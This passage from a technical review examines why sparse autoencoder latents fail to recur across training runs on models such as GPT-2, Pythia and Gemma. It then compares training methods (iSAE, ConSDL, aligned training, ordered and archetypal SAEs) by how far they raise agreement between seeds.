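These correlations don't explain why a latent fails to recur. It may represent nothing in the model, or something real that the SAE has not yet learned properly. The distinction matters most for rare latents, because the SAE has the fewest examples from which to learn them. If final firing frequency is a fair guide, a latent in Song and colleagues' rarest group fired at most about 1,200 times over the 500 million training tokens, while one in their most common group fired at least 13 million times. A low similarity of 0.514 after so few examples is weak evidence that the latent is an artefact.

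Ghosh and colleagues show how much agreement can depend on data. They compared SAEs trained on smaller samples with one trained on 500 million tokens from Gemma 2 2B, using the strict rule that both encoder and decoder must match:

| Training tokens | BatchTopK, shared latents | ReLU, shared latents |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 28.9% | 47.3% |

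Most of the BatchTopK latents that matched at 50 million tokens would have looked like failures to match at 5 million. The figures are probably higher than fresh seeds would give. In two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues describe, the latent has the same number in both SAEs, which would be very unlikely unless both runs started from the same weights. The figures also do not separate rare latents from common ones.

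Under-training cannot be the whole explanation, however. In Gerasimov and colleagues' longest runs, about 8% of latents were still unstable after 10 billion tokens. Unstable latents in their shorter runs fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, and a latent firing at that rate would fire about 18 million times in 10 billion tokens. A shortage of examples might still explain the rarest unstable latents, but it does not explain the typical one, or the unmatched latents in Paulo and Belrose's runs that fired more often than many matched ones.

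Latents that persistently fail to recur may still be real. Gerasimov and colleagues built an SAE from latents that had recurred in many runs and trained it briefly. Some latents then drifted towards directions that recur less often, which suggests that those directions help with reconstruction. A clear explanation is not enough to show that a latent is real, because SAEs trained on a GPT-2 with random weights also produced latents with high explanation scores.

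Rare latents may also be unstable because the dictionary has too few latents to cover rare features, as in Song and colleagues' synthetic experiments. In that case, more of the same text would help little. An experiment could distinguish this cause from a lack of examples by adding many more passages on which a chosen set of rare, unmatched latents fires. If those latents began to recur at the same width, the cause was a lack of examples, but if they recurred only in a wider dictionary, the cause was too few latents.

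Until someone does this, discarding unstable latents is risky. Song and colleagues note that features for minority groups, languages with little training text and infrequent behaviours may be less consistent across runs, so a preference for stable latents could exclude them. A latent may also fail to recur because every run finds the same small region of activation space but describes it with different directions, which is unrelated to whether the latent is real or how it was trained.

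## Subspaces shared by latents that do not recur

Two runs can learn different individual latents that together span the same subspace of activation space. When data lie on a circle, for example, three decoder vectors can rotate freely in the circle's plane, so two runs may have no matching latents even though both sets span that plane. Gerasimov and colleagues asked whether something similar happens in GPT-2. If it does, the latents that fail to recur may represent the same information in different ways, and researchers could compare runs by the subspaces that groups of latents span.

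### How many dimensions unstable latents use

Gerasimov and colleagues placed the decoder vectors of a group of latents side by side in a matrix and computed its singular value decomposition. This finds perpendicular directions and ranks them by how much of the vectors' combined squared length lies along each. The singular value σᵢ is the square root of that amount. With pᵢ = σᵢ / Σσⱼ as each direction's share of the total, the effective rank is

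exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

If r directions have equal singular values and all others have zero, the effective rank is r. Two directions with singular values of 3 and 1 have an effective rank of about 1.75, because the second contributes less than the first.

Larger groups usually have a higher effective rank, so Gerasimov and colleagues compared groups of equal size, averaging over 50 random subsamples of the larger ones. GPT-2's activations have 768 dimensions:

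| Latents with a match in | Effective rank / 768 | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|
| none of the 95 other runs | 0.587 | 451 |
| at most 4 | 0.649 | 498 |
| at least 91 | 0.808 | 621 |
| all 95 | 0.804 | 617 |

The paper reports no random baseline for these figures, but we can estimate one. A group's effective rank cannot exceed its number of vectors, so each group had at least 621 latents. It probably had no more than about 1,600, the number of unstable latents in the main experiment. Random directions would score about 0.70 with 621 vectors and 0.93 with 1,600. The unstable latents score below this range, so they are more concentrated than random directions would be.

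Still, a shared subspace of 451 dimensions constrains the direction of any particular latent very little. Among 1,600 random directions, the closest to a given latent would have a cosine of about 0.16 with it in 451 dimensions, compared with 0.12 in 768. If the unstable latents from two runs pointed in random directions within the same 451 dimensions, there would therefore still be no matches at a threshold of 0.7.

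### Using one run's subspace to describe another's latents

A similar effective rank in every run does not mean that the runs use the same dimensions. To test this, Gerasimov and colleagues took the r leading directions of one run's unstable latents and measured how much of another run's unstable latents they captured:

captured share = ‖P X′‖² / ‖X′‖²

Here X′ holds the second run's decoder vectors, and P projects them onto the r directions from the first run. For each r, they compared this share with the share captured by the second run's own r leading directions. The two curves were close for both unstable and stable latents.

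Random directions would not produce this agreement. The 384 leading directions of 1,600 random vectors would capture about 78% of those vectors' squared length, but only 50% of the squared length of another random set. The unstable latents of different runs therefore lie disproportionately in the same dimensions.

Unstable latents from different runs could share a subspace because the activations vary mostly within it. Any SAE has to put its decoder vectors where the activations vary, and Gerasimov and colleagues note that attention is known to produce low-dimensional structure in transformers. A useful control would be to describe one run's unstable latents with the leading directions of another run's stable latents. If that worked equally well, the shared subspace would reflect the activations in general rather than anything specific to unstable latents.

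Their second test found that unstable latents can often be recognised from their decoder vectors. They trained a logistic regression to do this on one run, then applied it to other runs. Its F1 score, which combines the share of unstable latents it finds with the share of its "unstable" labels that are correct, was about 0.73 when "unstable" meant having no match in any other run. It was 0.67 when they also counted latents with a match in up to 10% of runs. Labelling every latent unstable would score only about 0.2. The scores hardly changed when the classifier was applied to a new run.

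The linear classifier's success means that unstable decoder vectors tend to point towards one side of activation space, which is the same in every run. A linear classifier cannot detect subspace membership itself, because a subspace that contains a vector also contains its negative, and the classifier scores the two in opposite ways.

### Concepts that need several dimensions

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, offer a reason why runs might learn different latents for the same information. They argue that many concepts occupy a curved, low-dimensional region, or manifold, instead of a single direction. In layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, they found the days of the week arranged in a circle, years along a helix and colours on a bowl-shaped surface. These shapes affect the model's behaviour. Moving an activation step by step from the average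 activation for one day towards that for the next smoothly shifted the model's predictions from one day to the other.

An SAE can represent such a region in several ways. In what Bhalla and colleagues call capture, a small fixed group of latents spans the whole region and is active at every point on it. In shattering, each latent covers its own patch, and only a few are active at once. Dilution lies between the two, with many overlapping latents active in changing combinations. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that SAEs are unstable because a region can have many equivalent bases or tilings, so different initial weights lead to different but equally valid dictionaries.

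The argument is simplest for capture. If D holds the decoder vectors that span a concept's subspace and z their activations, then for any rotation Q

Dz = (DQᵀ)(Qz)

Rotating the decoder vectors and their activations together does not change the reconstruction. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, conclude from this that the natural unit is the subspace and that no basis within it is special. Ordinary SAEs have less freedom to rotate, because a rotation can make some activations negative, which most SAEs do not allow. A rotation can also change the L1 penalty. A unit-length point that lies along one latent has a total activation of 1, but if the same point lies halfway between two perpendicular latents, the total is 1.41.

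The penalty also encourages an SAE to use more latents than a concept has dimensions. A third latent halfway between the two would bring the cost of that point back to 1, even though the first two already span the plane. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove that extra directions of this kind lower the L1 objective when a concept's values are spread evenly over a sphere, the penalty is not too large and each input gets its best possible code. They also prove that if only k latents may be active on a concept with d dimensions, and k is less than d, the number of latents needed for a maximum error ε grows at least as fast as

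(1/ε)^((d − k)/k)

With one active latent, halving the error at least doubles this bound in two dimensions and quadruples it in three. Each extra latent adds another position that can differ between runs.

### Testing the account on artificial data and Llama

Bhalla and colleagues first tested their three regimes on artificial data with 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres, helices and line segments. Each activation had 128 dimensions and was the sum of points from four shapes. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents, varying the number active at a time (k) from 3 to 25. Small groups of latents reconstructed the shapes best near k = 4. At lower k, unrelated shapes shared latents, and at high k, many redundant latents were active for the same point.

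The experiments on Llama 3.1 8B used five types of SAE with 32,768 or 65,536 latents, trained on 500 million tokens. For each concept, a greedy search picked latents one at a time, always taking the one that explained the most remaining variance. Reconstruction kept improving well past the number of dimensions the concept occupies, so these SAEs were in the diluted regime. Individual latents responded to part of a concept. Among the latents for years, for example, some fired on years with the same final digit, while others tracked the decade.

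These experiments support the claim that SAEs split concepts among many latents, but they do not test whether this splitting causes disagreement between seeds. The closest comparison in the study was between different SAEs, including ones of different types. Their decoder vectors aligned poorly, but their activations on inputs from a single concept aligned strongly. Some of that alignment is unavoidable because, as Bhalla and colleagues point out, any SAE that reconstructs activations well must preserve their geometry.

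Different tilings are not always equally good. If a concept's values were spread evenly around a circle, shifting the tiles around it would not worsen the fit. But the days of the week form seven separate clusters, and a dictionary with one latent per day fits them better than one whose latents fall between days. The SAEs that Bhalla and colleagues trained did have latents selective for single days. We would expect different seeds to agree on a concept like this.

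Small subspaces also make matches easy to find. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues trained a model that switches blocks of directions on and off together, and found that blocks for the image model DINOv3 used about two to four dimensions on average, even when they could use 16. Four evenly spaced latents guarantee a match above 0.7 in two dimensions, as on the circle, and ten well-spaced latents do so in three. Concepts often have more latents than that. For example, Dalili and Mahdavi selected 77 latents that responded to the names of months in one SAE for Mistral 7B. A free choice of basis can therefore leave a latent unmatched only if its concept has few latents for its number of dimensions, or if the latents point partly outside the concept's subspace.

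### Crowded regions and matched activations

Lim and colleagues found that latents in crowded regions recur more often, although the account would lead us to expect the opposite. They found this on both GPT-2 small and the Pythia models. On GPT-2, crowding alone predicted stability with an AUROC of 0.698, better than any of their other statistics.

They considered whether a shared subspace could explain the result, since a latent in a region that every run fills would match some neighbour whether or not the two represent the same thing. The activation correlations they measured are evidence against this. Matched latents fire on the same tokens, most consistently in crowded regions, while the next-closest latents do not. The runs had therefore tiled the space in the same way, which would not happen if each run could arrive at any of several equivalent tilings.

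This evidence covers only stable latents, while the account of Gerasimov and colleagues is about unstable ones, so both could be right. Crowding also doesn't conflict with the effective ranks, because it depends on a latent's ten nearest neighbours, while effective rank depends on how the whole group spreads out. Unstable latents could be far from their nearest neighbours and still leave a few hundred of GPT-2's 768 dimensions unused.

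### Small groups of latents in a protein model

A more demanding test checks whether the small group of latents around one unstable latent spans the same subspace in each run. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, did this for Boltz-1, a model that predicts protein structures. They studied five latents whose average cosine with their matches in two other seeds was only 0.21 to 0.41. Four responded to amino acids that bind zinc, and one to a particular histidine in kinases, a group of enzymes. Protein annotations and sequences supported all five descriptions, so these latents were unstable but still had a recognisable meaning.

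For each one, Jedryszek and Crook found up to eight latents in every seed whose activations correlated most strongly with it, and compared the subspaces that these groups spanned. Their overlap score is the average squared cosine of the angles between two subspaces. It is 1 for identical subspaces and about 0.02 for random eight-dimensional ones.

| Latents | Mean overlap across seeds |
|---|---|
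| The five unstable latents | 0.13 |
| Latents that failed an interpretability test | 0.23 |
| Latents for single amino acids | 0.36 |

The five groups overlapped more than random subspaces would, but less than the groups around latents with no clear meaning. Jedryszek and Crook found no evidence of a shared subspace when latents were grouped this way. They caution that five latents are a small sample and that they did not try other group sizes or correlation thresholds. The SAEs were also far from sparse, with 256 active latents for 384-dimensional activations. No dictionary can meet the spark condition with that many active latents, so the result may not hold for sparser SAEs.

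### Different axes or different features

Gerasimov and colleagues show that basis choice is sufficient to cause instability, using a synthetic model in which features confined to a plane failed to recur. They describe the GPT-2 results as evidence for this mechanism but do not claim that it explains every unstable latent.

Another explanation fits the same measurements. Unstable latents in GPT-2 often respond to spelling, such as words that contain "cran". Suppose the model has a separate direction for each of thousands of word fragments, all within the same few hundred dimensions, and the SAE has too few latents to represent them all. Each run would learn different fragments. The unstable latents would have a low effective rank, one run's subspace would fit another's, and a classifier could transfer between runs. But the runs would have found different features, so combining them would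 add information.

If the runs had only rotated the same set of latents, a weighted sum of latents from one run should reproduce an unmatched latent from the other. In Li's ablation study on image models, such sums gave a good match for very few of the poorly matched pairs. This is evidence against simple rotation in those models, but weaker evidence against the other explanation, shifted tilings. Two tiles that together cover a third usually extend beyond it, so their sum would also be active on inputs where the third is inactive.

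## Training methods that make independent runs agree

Two runs can disagree because several dictionaries fit the activations equally well, or because training doesn't reach the best one. Researchers have tried to remove both causes by changing the SAE or its loss. Each run still starts from its own random weights and uses nothing from other runs. On small models, the best-documented changes raise the mean similarity of matched latents from roughly 0.75–0.8 to 0.85 or slightly higher. Nobody has shown that they do the same for dictionaries with hundreds of thousands of latents.

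### iSAE: signed activations, a penalty and a multi-step encoder

Nelson and colleagues changed the TopK SAE to bring it closer to meeting the conditions of their uniqueness theorem. They first allowed negative activations by using AbsTopK, an existing activation function that keeps the k entries of largest magnitude along with their signs. One latent can then represent both positive and negative values of a quantity, so the SAE no longer needs pairs of nearly opposite decoder vectors, which violate the theorem's conditions.

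They also penalised similarity among latents that the encoder could easily confuse. For each input, they take the group G of 2k latents with the largest encoder outputs before the cut to k. If D_G holds the decoder vectors of this group, the penalty is

R(G) = tr((D_GᵀD_G)²) / |G| − 1

R(G) is the sum of squared cosines between a vector and the others in group G, averaged over all vectors in the group. It is zero when all the vectors are perpendicular. During training, R(G) is estimated by drawing a random Gaussian vector n and computing ‖D_GᵀD_G n‖²/|G|, which equals R(G) + 1 on average.

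Their remaining change replaces the one-step encoder with five steps, starting from z⁽⁰⁾ = 0:

z⁽ⁱ⁾ = AbsTopK(M z⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾ + W(x − b))

Here W is the usual encoder matrix, b is an offset and M is an extra matrix that the SAE learns. A special case shows why the extra steps could help. If W = Dᵀ and M = I − DᵀD, the expression in brackets equals

z + Dᵀ(x − b − Dz)

Each step then compares the decoder vectors with the part of the activation that the current code leaves unexplained. A one-step encoder cannot make this correction, because it computes each latent's output without using information about which others are active.

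Nelson and colleagues call an SAE with signed activations and the penalty an identifiable SAE, or iSAE. Adding the multi-step encoder gives iSAE-ME. On synthetic data with random feature directions, iSAE-ME reached a PW-MCC of 0.999, compared with 0.935 for signed activations alone. Its active latents were also nearly identical across runs, with an IoU of 0.997. On harder data with clustered directions, iSAE-ME reached a PW-MCC of 0.932, compared with 0.633 for plain TopK.

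The results on Pythia 160M were quite different:

| SAE | Squared error | PW-MCC | IoU of active latents | Code error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.166 | 0.813 | 0.398 | 0.492 |
| With signed activations | 0.177 | 0.873 | 0.631 | 0.212 |
| With the penalty too (iSAE) | 0.179 | 0.858 | 0.526 | 0.256 |
| With the multi-step encoder too (iSAE-ME) | 0.148 | 0.797 | 0.375 | 0.297 |

Signed activations account for the whole gain in dictionary agreement. The penalty and the multi-step encoder each reduced agreement, and iSAE-ME scored slightly below plain TopK despite having the best reconstruction. The four SAEs ranked in the same order on DINOv2, with PW-MCC between 0.807 and 0.862.

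As intended, the penalty lowered the decoder vectors' average sum of squared cosines on Pythia from 0.183 to 0.114, close to the 0.10 of random directions. When Nelson and colleagues recomputed the codes with orthogonal matching pursuit, the penalty raised the overlap between runs from 0.398 to 0.472, so the penalised dictionaries determined the codes better. But with the SAE's own encoder, IoU fell from 0.631 to 0.526 on Pythia, though it rose from 0.524 to 0.585 on DINOv2.

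Nelson and colleagues attribute the multi-step encoder's failure to optimisation. The encoder reconstructs activations better than the others, so it is expressive enough, but separate runs seem to reach different solutions. A flexible encoder may even make this worse, because it can reconstruct activations well with many dictionaries.

Signed activations need no extra computation, and the penalty adds very little. The multi-step encoder adds 10–15% to training time at this width. Memory could become a bigger problem in wider SAEs. If M has an entry for every pair of latents, as the formula suggests, it grows from 17 million entries at width 4,096 to 4.3 billion at width 65,536.

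Signed latents are also harder to switch off. In a benchmark test where researchers remove an unwanted concept by setting latents to zero, TopK scored 0.381 and the SAE with signed activations scored 0.330. Nelson and colleagues suggest that the test may favour TopK, because zero clearly means that a concept is absent only when activations cannot be negative.

### ConSDL: solving for each code

In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) remove the encoder. Their method, Consistent Sparse Dictionary Learning (ConSDL), searches for the best code for each input, as classical sparse coding does. They reason that updates to the decoder vectors depend on the codes, so an encoder that produces poor codes also moves the decoder vectors in the wrong directions.

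They tested part of this reasoning on synthetic data by freezing trained dictionaries and searching for better codes. One TopK SAE had recovered 3,072 features almost perfectly. The search raised the correlation between its codes and the true ones from 0.862 to 0.947, so its encoder had not used all the information in the dictionary. For a TopK SAE with 12,288 latents, the correlation was 0.023 before and after the search, because the dictionary was wrong. Better codes can therefore help such an SAE only if they are available during training.

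ConSDL repeats three steps for each batch of activations:

1. It finds a code a, with no negative entries, that minimises ½‖x − Da − c‖² + λ‖a‖₁. This takes 30 iterations of FISTA, a standard algorithm for such problems.
2. It keeps the same latents active but refits their activations without the L1 penalty, which corrects the shrinkage that the penalty causes.
3. It holds the codes fixed and updates the dictionary to reduce the reconstruction error. An extra penalty pushes a latent away from the most similar latent active on the same input if their cosine is above a set margin.

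Choi and colleagues removed parts of the method to see what each contributes. These are the results on Pythia 160M with 12,288 latents, of which about 110 to 130 were active per token:

| Version | Mean matched cosine | Dead latents | Near-duplicate latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search only | 0.29 | 9,767 | 2,144 |
| Search and similarity penalty | 0.30 | 8,652 | 239 |
| Search and refitting | 0.84 | 0 | 3,191 |
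| Full method | 0.81 | 0 | 0 |

When Choi and colleagues searched for codes without refitting, they had to double the L1 penalty to reach a similar sparsity, and most latents died. The version without the similarity penalty scored higher than the full method, but near-duplicates inflated its score. After they removed latents that had a cosine of at least 0.6 with another latent, its mean score fell from 0.84 to 0.79.

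On synthetic data, ConSDL came close to full recovery in all 16 combinations of dictionary size and frequency skew. In the hardest combination, with 12,288 features and the most unequal frequencies, its recovery score was 0.92. TopK scored 0.36, and iSAE without the multi-step encoder scored 0.26. The features in this data had only positive weights, whereas those in the iSAE study could have either sign. Each team tested its method on data that suited its own rule about signs, so neither synthetic result is a fair comparison of the two methods.

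The same tests show why agreement should not be the only target. The matching-pursuit SAE (MP-SAE), one of the baselines, picks latents one at a time to explain what remains of the activation. In the hardest setting, its runs had an agreement of 0.60 but a recovery of only 0.19. More than 2,000 of its latents were near-duplicates, so latents in every run may have clustered around the same few directions, such as the average activation. Agreement and recovery had a correlation of 0.90 across all methods and settings, but exceptions like this one make it necessary to check for duplicates when agreement is high.

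### ConSDL on real activations

Choi and colleagues then trained dictionaries on two language models, GPT-2 small and Pythia 160M, and two image models, DINOv2 and CLIP, which matches images with captions. They used three widths (3,072, 6,144 and 12,288), each with about 32, 64 or 128 active latents. They ran each setting with three seeds, which changed both the initial weights and the data order. The table averages over the nine settings for each model. Dictionary agreement is the mean cosine after Hungarian matching, and code agreement is the correlation between the activations of matched latents.

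| Model | Dictionary, TopK | Dictionary, ConSDL | Codes, TopK | Codes, ConSDL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| DINOv2 | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| GPT-2 small | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.82 |

ConSDL's dictionary agreement was 0.11 higher than TopK's on every model, which is good evidence that the method works at these sizes. The paper's headline gains of 17.6% for dictionaries and 35.9% for codes somewhat overstate its advantage, because they compare ConSDL with the average of six baselines, including Matryoshka SAEs, which scored only 0.53 and 0.51. Against the baseline with the highest average over the four models on each measure, the gains were 1.9% and 13.3%. On Pythia, ConSDL's dictionary agreement was 0.8% below the best baseline's.

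However, the comparison with MP-SAE is a little unfair to ConSDL. MP-SAE had the highest overall dictionary agreement of any baseline, at 0.82, but about a quarter of its latents were dead or near-duplicates, while almost all of ConSDL's were alive and distinct. ConSDL's codes also agreed much better, at 0.78 compared with 0.49 for MP-SAE.

The 35.9% gain in code agreement may also be too high because Choi and colleagues may not have corrected iSAE's score for reversed signs. Two signed latents can match perfectly except for sign, and their activations then have a correlation of −1 unless the comparison corrects for it. Nelson and colleagues made this correction and found that signed activations made codes agree more. Choi and colleagues do not mention a correction, and iSAE had the lowest code agreement in their comparison, 0.43. They also report two different code agreements for iSAE in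 one CLIP setting, 0.37 in one table and 0.59 in another. Correcting iSAE's score would lower the 35.9% gain but would not affect the comparison with TopK.

ConSDL dictionaries still agree less as they get wider. On CLIP with about 32 active latents, their agreement fell from 0.85 to 0.64 as the width quadrupled, while TopK's fell from 0.80 to 0.48. With about 128 active latents at the largest width, roughly 9,000 of ConSDL's 12,288 latents had an average cosine above 0.7 with their matches in the other two runs, compared with about 4,000 for a ReLU SAE.

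The higher agreement does not seem to make the latents less useful. Choi and colleagues tested how well one or five latents could identify a given concept on 113 text-classification tasks and six image datasets. ConSDL performed close to the best baseline in most cases and better than every baseline in some.

The main disadvantage of ConSDL is speed. At the largest width on Pythia, training took 10.45 microseconds per token on an H100 GPU, ten times as long as TopK. For 500 million tokens, this is about an hour and a half instead of nine minutes, not counting the time to run the language model. ConSDL is also slower after training, because it has no encoder and must run a separate search for every new token. Computing a code took 8.22 microseconds with ConSDL and 0.37 with TopK.

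### Aligned training

Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, keep the one-step encoder but add a constraint. If a latent has encoder vector e and decoder vector d, they require that

e·d = 1

To see why, suppose an activation comes from this latent alone, so that x = zd, and ignore the offsets. The encoder computes e·x = z(e·d), which equals the correct value z only if e·d is 1. For the encoder to recover z exactly when other latents are active, e would also have to be perpendicular to every other decoder vector, which an overcomplete SAE cannot achieve for all its latents.

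The SAE learns a free vector a for each latent and computes the encoder vector from it:

e = a + ((1 − a·d) / ‖d‖²) d

Multiplying both sides by d confirms that e·d = 1. The constraint has no strength coefficient to tune and removes one free parameter per latent.

Brzozowski and Chung got the idea from existing SAEs for Pythia 70M, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 2B, in which e·d values fell into two clusters, one near zero. In a Pythia SAE, a latent's e·d had a correlation of 0.65 with its highest cosine similarity to any latent in a larger dictionary. Latents with a low e·d were usually missing from the larger dictionary.

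The experiments used SAEs with about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents, trained on Pythia 160M and Gemma 2 2B. Aligned training improved reconstruction at nearly every level of sparsity and almost eliminated dead latents. Agreement between seeds was measured on Gemma SAEs with 65,000 latents, 20 of them active at a time, using MMCS, the mean cosine similarity between each latent and its nearest neighbour in another SAE. The aligned TopK SAEs were closer to each other than the standard ones were throughout training, and the gap widened. The paper plots this result without stating the values, so the gain is hard to compare with those from other methods.

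Brzozowski and Chung's explanation is that the constraint removes the freedom to rotate the encoder and decoder independently. But any dictionary can satisfy the constraint, because for any decoder vector d, the encoder vector d/‖d‖² satisfies it. Two runs can therefore satisfy it perfectly and have completely different decoder vectors, so any gain in agreement must come from how the constraint affects training.

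One likely reason for the higher MMCS is that fewer latents are dead. About 20% of latents were dead in the standard ReLU SAEs with 4,000 latents. Dead latents lower MMCS, so reviving them would raise the score even if the other latents agreed no better. Training was also short, usually 50 million tokens, which is fewer than 800 per latent at the largest width, so an SAE that merely learns faster would look more stable. Measuring only living latents after longer training would show whether any other benefit remains.

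Weight tying, an older and stricter constraint, makes e and d identical. It also reduced dead latents in these experiments, but it made reconstruction worse. Aligned training avoids this problem because it leaves the encoder vector free to vary in every direction perpendicular to d.

### Ordered latents

Ordered SAEs, from Wang and colleagues, make each latent's position in the list meaningful. The loss averages over reconstructions that use only the first ℓ latents:

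Σ_ℓ p(ℓ) ‖x − D_{1…ℓ} z_{1…ℓ}‖²

where p(ℓ) is the weight on each length. Early latents appear in more of these reconstructions, so training favours putting the most useful directions first. Matryoshka SAEs do the same with a handful of lengths, while ordered SAEs cover all of them.

It is not obvious why this should raise agreement, since Hungarian matching ignores the order of latents. Wang and colleagues present a theorem that the ordered loss recovers the true dictionary exactly, in order of frequency, if that dictionary meets the spark condition, but the theorem fails when features occur together. Suppose features 1 and 2 often occur together with positive weights, and an SAE has learned both correctly. Tilting latent 1's decoder vector slightly towards feature 2 reduces the error of the reconstruction that uses only latent 1 by an amount proportional to the tilt. The error of the full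 reconstruction, which was zero, grows only with the square of the tilt. A small enough tilt therefore lowers the total loss, so the true dictionary does not minimize it.

Ordered SAEs have had mixed results on toy problems. With 100 features in 80 dimensions, ordered SAEs that also froze latents one after another during training had an agreement of 0.664 and a recovery of 0.814, compared with 0.572 and 0.479 for a plain TopK SAE. With 32 features of nearly equal frequency, ordered, TopK and Matryoshka SAEs all had a recovery of about 0.9.

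On Gemma 2 2B, with 4,096 latents, ordered SAEs had lower average agreement than two Matryoshka variants. The early latents of ordered SAEs agreed more, but their lead over the closer variant disappeared somewhere between the first 1,024 and the first 2,048 latents. Wang and colleagues did not compare ordered SAEs with plain TopK SAEs on a real model. Matryoshka SAEs are a weak baseline, since they agreed far less than TopK SAEs in Song and colleagues' runs on Gemma. Ordered SAEs also take more computation to train, and they reconstructed activations slightly less well.

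### Weight penalties and firing rates

Jedryszek and Crook added an L2 penalty on the SAE's weights to the loss. Their decoder vectors have a fixed length, so in effect the penalty shrinks only the encoder. On Pythia 70M, with 16,384 latents and three seeds, the share of live latents that met Paulo and Belrose's strict rule rose from under 2% to about 35%. The mean similarity to the nearest neighbour rose from at most 0.32 to about 0.7.

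With the penalty and 40 active latents per token, only 1,699 of the 16,384 latents remained alive. If 35% of those were shared, that is about 600 latents, compared with fewer than 330 without the penalty. The number of shared latents therefore roughly doubled, a much smaller increase than the one in the percentage shared.

The baseline was also unusually poor. Its mean nearest-neighbour similarity was at most 0.32, while random directions would score about 0.19. Lim and colleagues found a similarity of 0.79 on the same model, with half as many latents and no weight penalty. The penalty may have helped mostly because the SAEs were too wide for their training. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that it works mainly by making the dictionary smaller, and that an ordinary SAE with about 1,500 latents would learn similar features, but they did not train one.

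*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2025) introduces group bias adaptation, which controls how often each latent fires. The method divides the latents into groups with different target frequencies. During training, it lowers a latent's encoder bias if the latent fires too often and raises it if the latent fires too rarely. These adjustments replace both the L1 penalty and the limit k, and they keep latents from dying. Groups with low targets also reserve part of the dictionary for rare features, which otherwise get fewer latents than their share.

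Chen and colleagues prove that a simplified version of the method recovers every true feature when activations are sparse sums of features with positive weights and meet some further conditions. Runs that all recover every feature must therefore agree, apart from the order of their latents. On Qwen2.5 1.5B, a small open language model, they report that the method learns more consistent features than TopK and balances sparsity and reconstruction equally well. They also report that SAEs with an L1 penalty are consistent, in line with the GPT-2 results of Paulo and Belrose and of Gerasimov and colleagues.

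### Comparing the methods

The tests of the other methods on language models differed in almost every respect:

| Method | Model | Width | Measure | Baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed activations | Pythia 160M | 4,096 | PW-MCC | TopK, 0.813 | 0.873 |
| iSAE-ME | Pythia 160M | 4,096 | PW-MCC | TopK, 0.813 | 0.797 |
| ConSDL | Pythia 160M | 3,072–12,288 | mean cosine of Hungarian pairs | TopK, 0.74 | 0.85 |
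| Aligned training | Gemma 2 2B | about 65,000 | MMCS | TopK | higher (plotted only) |
| Ordered SAE | Gemma 2 2B | 4,096 | mean cosine of Hungarian pairs | Matryoshka | lower on average, higher for early latents |
| L2 weight penalty | Pythia 70M | 16,384 | strict overlap of living latents | TopK, under 2% | about 35% |

These results don't support an overall ranking of the methods. Even on Pythia 160M, where the iSAE and ConSDL studies used nearly the same measure, TopK scored 0.813 in one and 0.74 in the other. This gap is larger than the difference between the two new methods' best scores, 0.873 and 0.85. The TopK gap is probably due to the iSAE study's narrower dictionary and to differences in layer and training text.

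Choi and colleagues made the only direct comparison. Averaged over their four models, dictionary agreement was 0.84 for ConSDL, 0.77 for iSAE without its multi-step encoder and 0.73 for TopK. On CLIP, iSAE scored above TopK in all nine settings. This is independent support for signed activations, although it does not separate their effect from that of the penalty. No study has run the same test on aligned training, ordered SAEs, weight penalties or group bias adaptation.

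Many latents could also lack a good match despite these mean scores. A mean cosine of 0.85 guarantees only that at least half of the latents have a match above 0.7. The ConSDL and iSAE results don't use Paulo and Belrose's strict rule, so we cannot say how far either method would raise the 42% they reported for Pythia 160M.

The widest dictionary in the table has about 65,000 latents, and the largest model has about 2 billion parameters. Paulo and Belrose's overlap of 30% came from SAEs twice as wide on a model with 8 billion parameters. Signed activations and aligned training could be tested at that width with almost no more compute than a standard SAE needs. ConSDL would need much more, but the test would still be possible. If its compute keeps growing in proportion to width, training a dictionary of 131,000 latents on 8 billion tokens from Pythia 160M would take about ten days on one H100,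 compared with one day for TopK.

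## Methods that share information between runs

Two SAEs that start from independent random weights share only the activations and the training procedure, so if both learn the same latent, one of these must be the reason. Some methods make the runs share something else, such as a starting dictionary or a penalty for disagreeing. This can raise agreement a great deal, but the agreement is then weaker evidence about the activations. For example, if the data lie on a circle, two runs that start with the same three evenly spaced decoder vectors would both keep them and agree perfectly, although any rotation of those vectors would fit equally well.

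### Archetypal SAEs

Fel and colleagues designed archetypal SAEs to make dictionaries for image models more stable. They first sort the activations into clusters with k-means, a standard algorithm, and compute the centre of each cluster. Each decoder vector must then be a weighted average of the centres c₁, c₂, …, plus a small correction:

dᵢ = wᵢ₁c₁ + wᵢ₂c₂ + … + λᵢ

The weights cannot be negative and must add up to 1, and the correction λᵢ can have length at most δ. Fel and colleagues reason that an ordinary decoder vector can point anywhere, including where there are no activations, so a small change in the data or the starting weights can produce a very different dictionary. Weighted averages of centres stay close to the data. The correction restores some of the flexibility lost by restricting decoder vectors to these averages.

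On DINOv2, with 2,000 latents and 32,000 cluster centres, the mean cosine of matched latents was 0.927 for archetypal SAEs and 0.542 for TopK SAEs. Explained variance was almost the same, at 89.3% and 89.5%. An older method, convex non-negative matrix factorisation, was about as consistent across runs (0.933) but explained only 55% of the variance.

Fel and colleagues also report gains that don't depend on comparing runs. In one test, they made collages of four objects and checked whether each kind of object had its own latent. On DINOv2, archetypal SAEs with the correction scored 0.945, and TopK SAEs scored 0.814.

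### Runs that begin with the same dictionary

In June 2026, Brzozowski and Chung objected that the archetypal runs had agreed from the start. The method computes the centres once and gives them to every run. Initially, latent 1 has all its weight on centre 1, latent 2 on centre 2 and so on, and every correction is zero. Two runs with different seeds therefore start with identical decoder vectors and differ only in their encoder weights and the order of the data.

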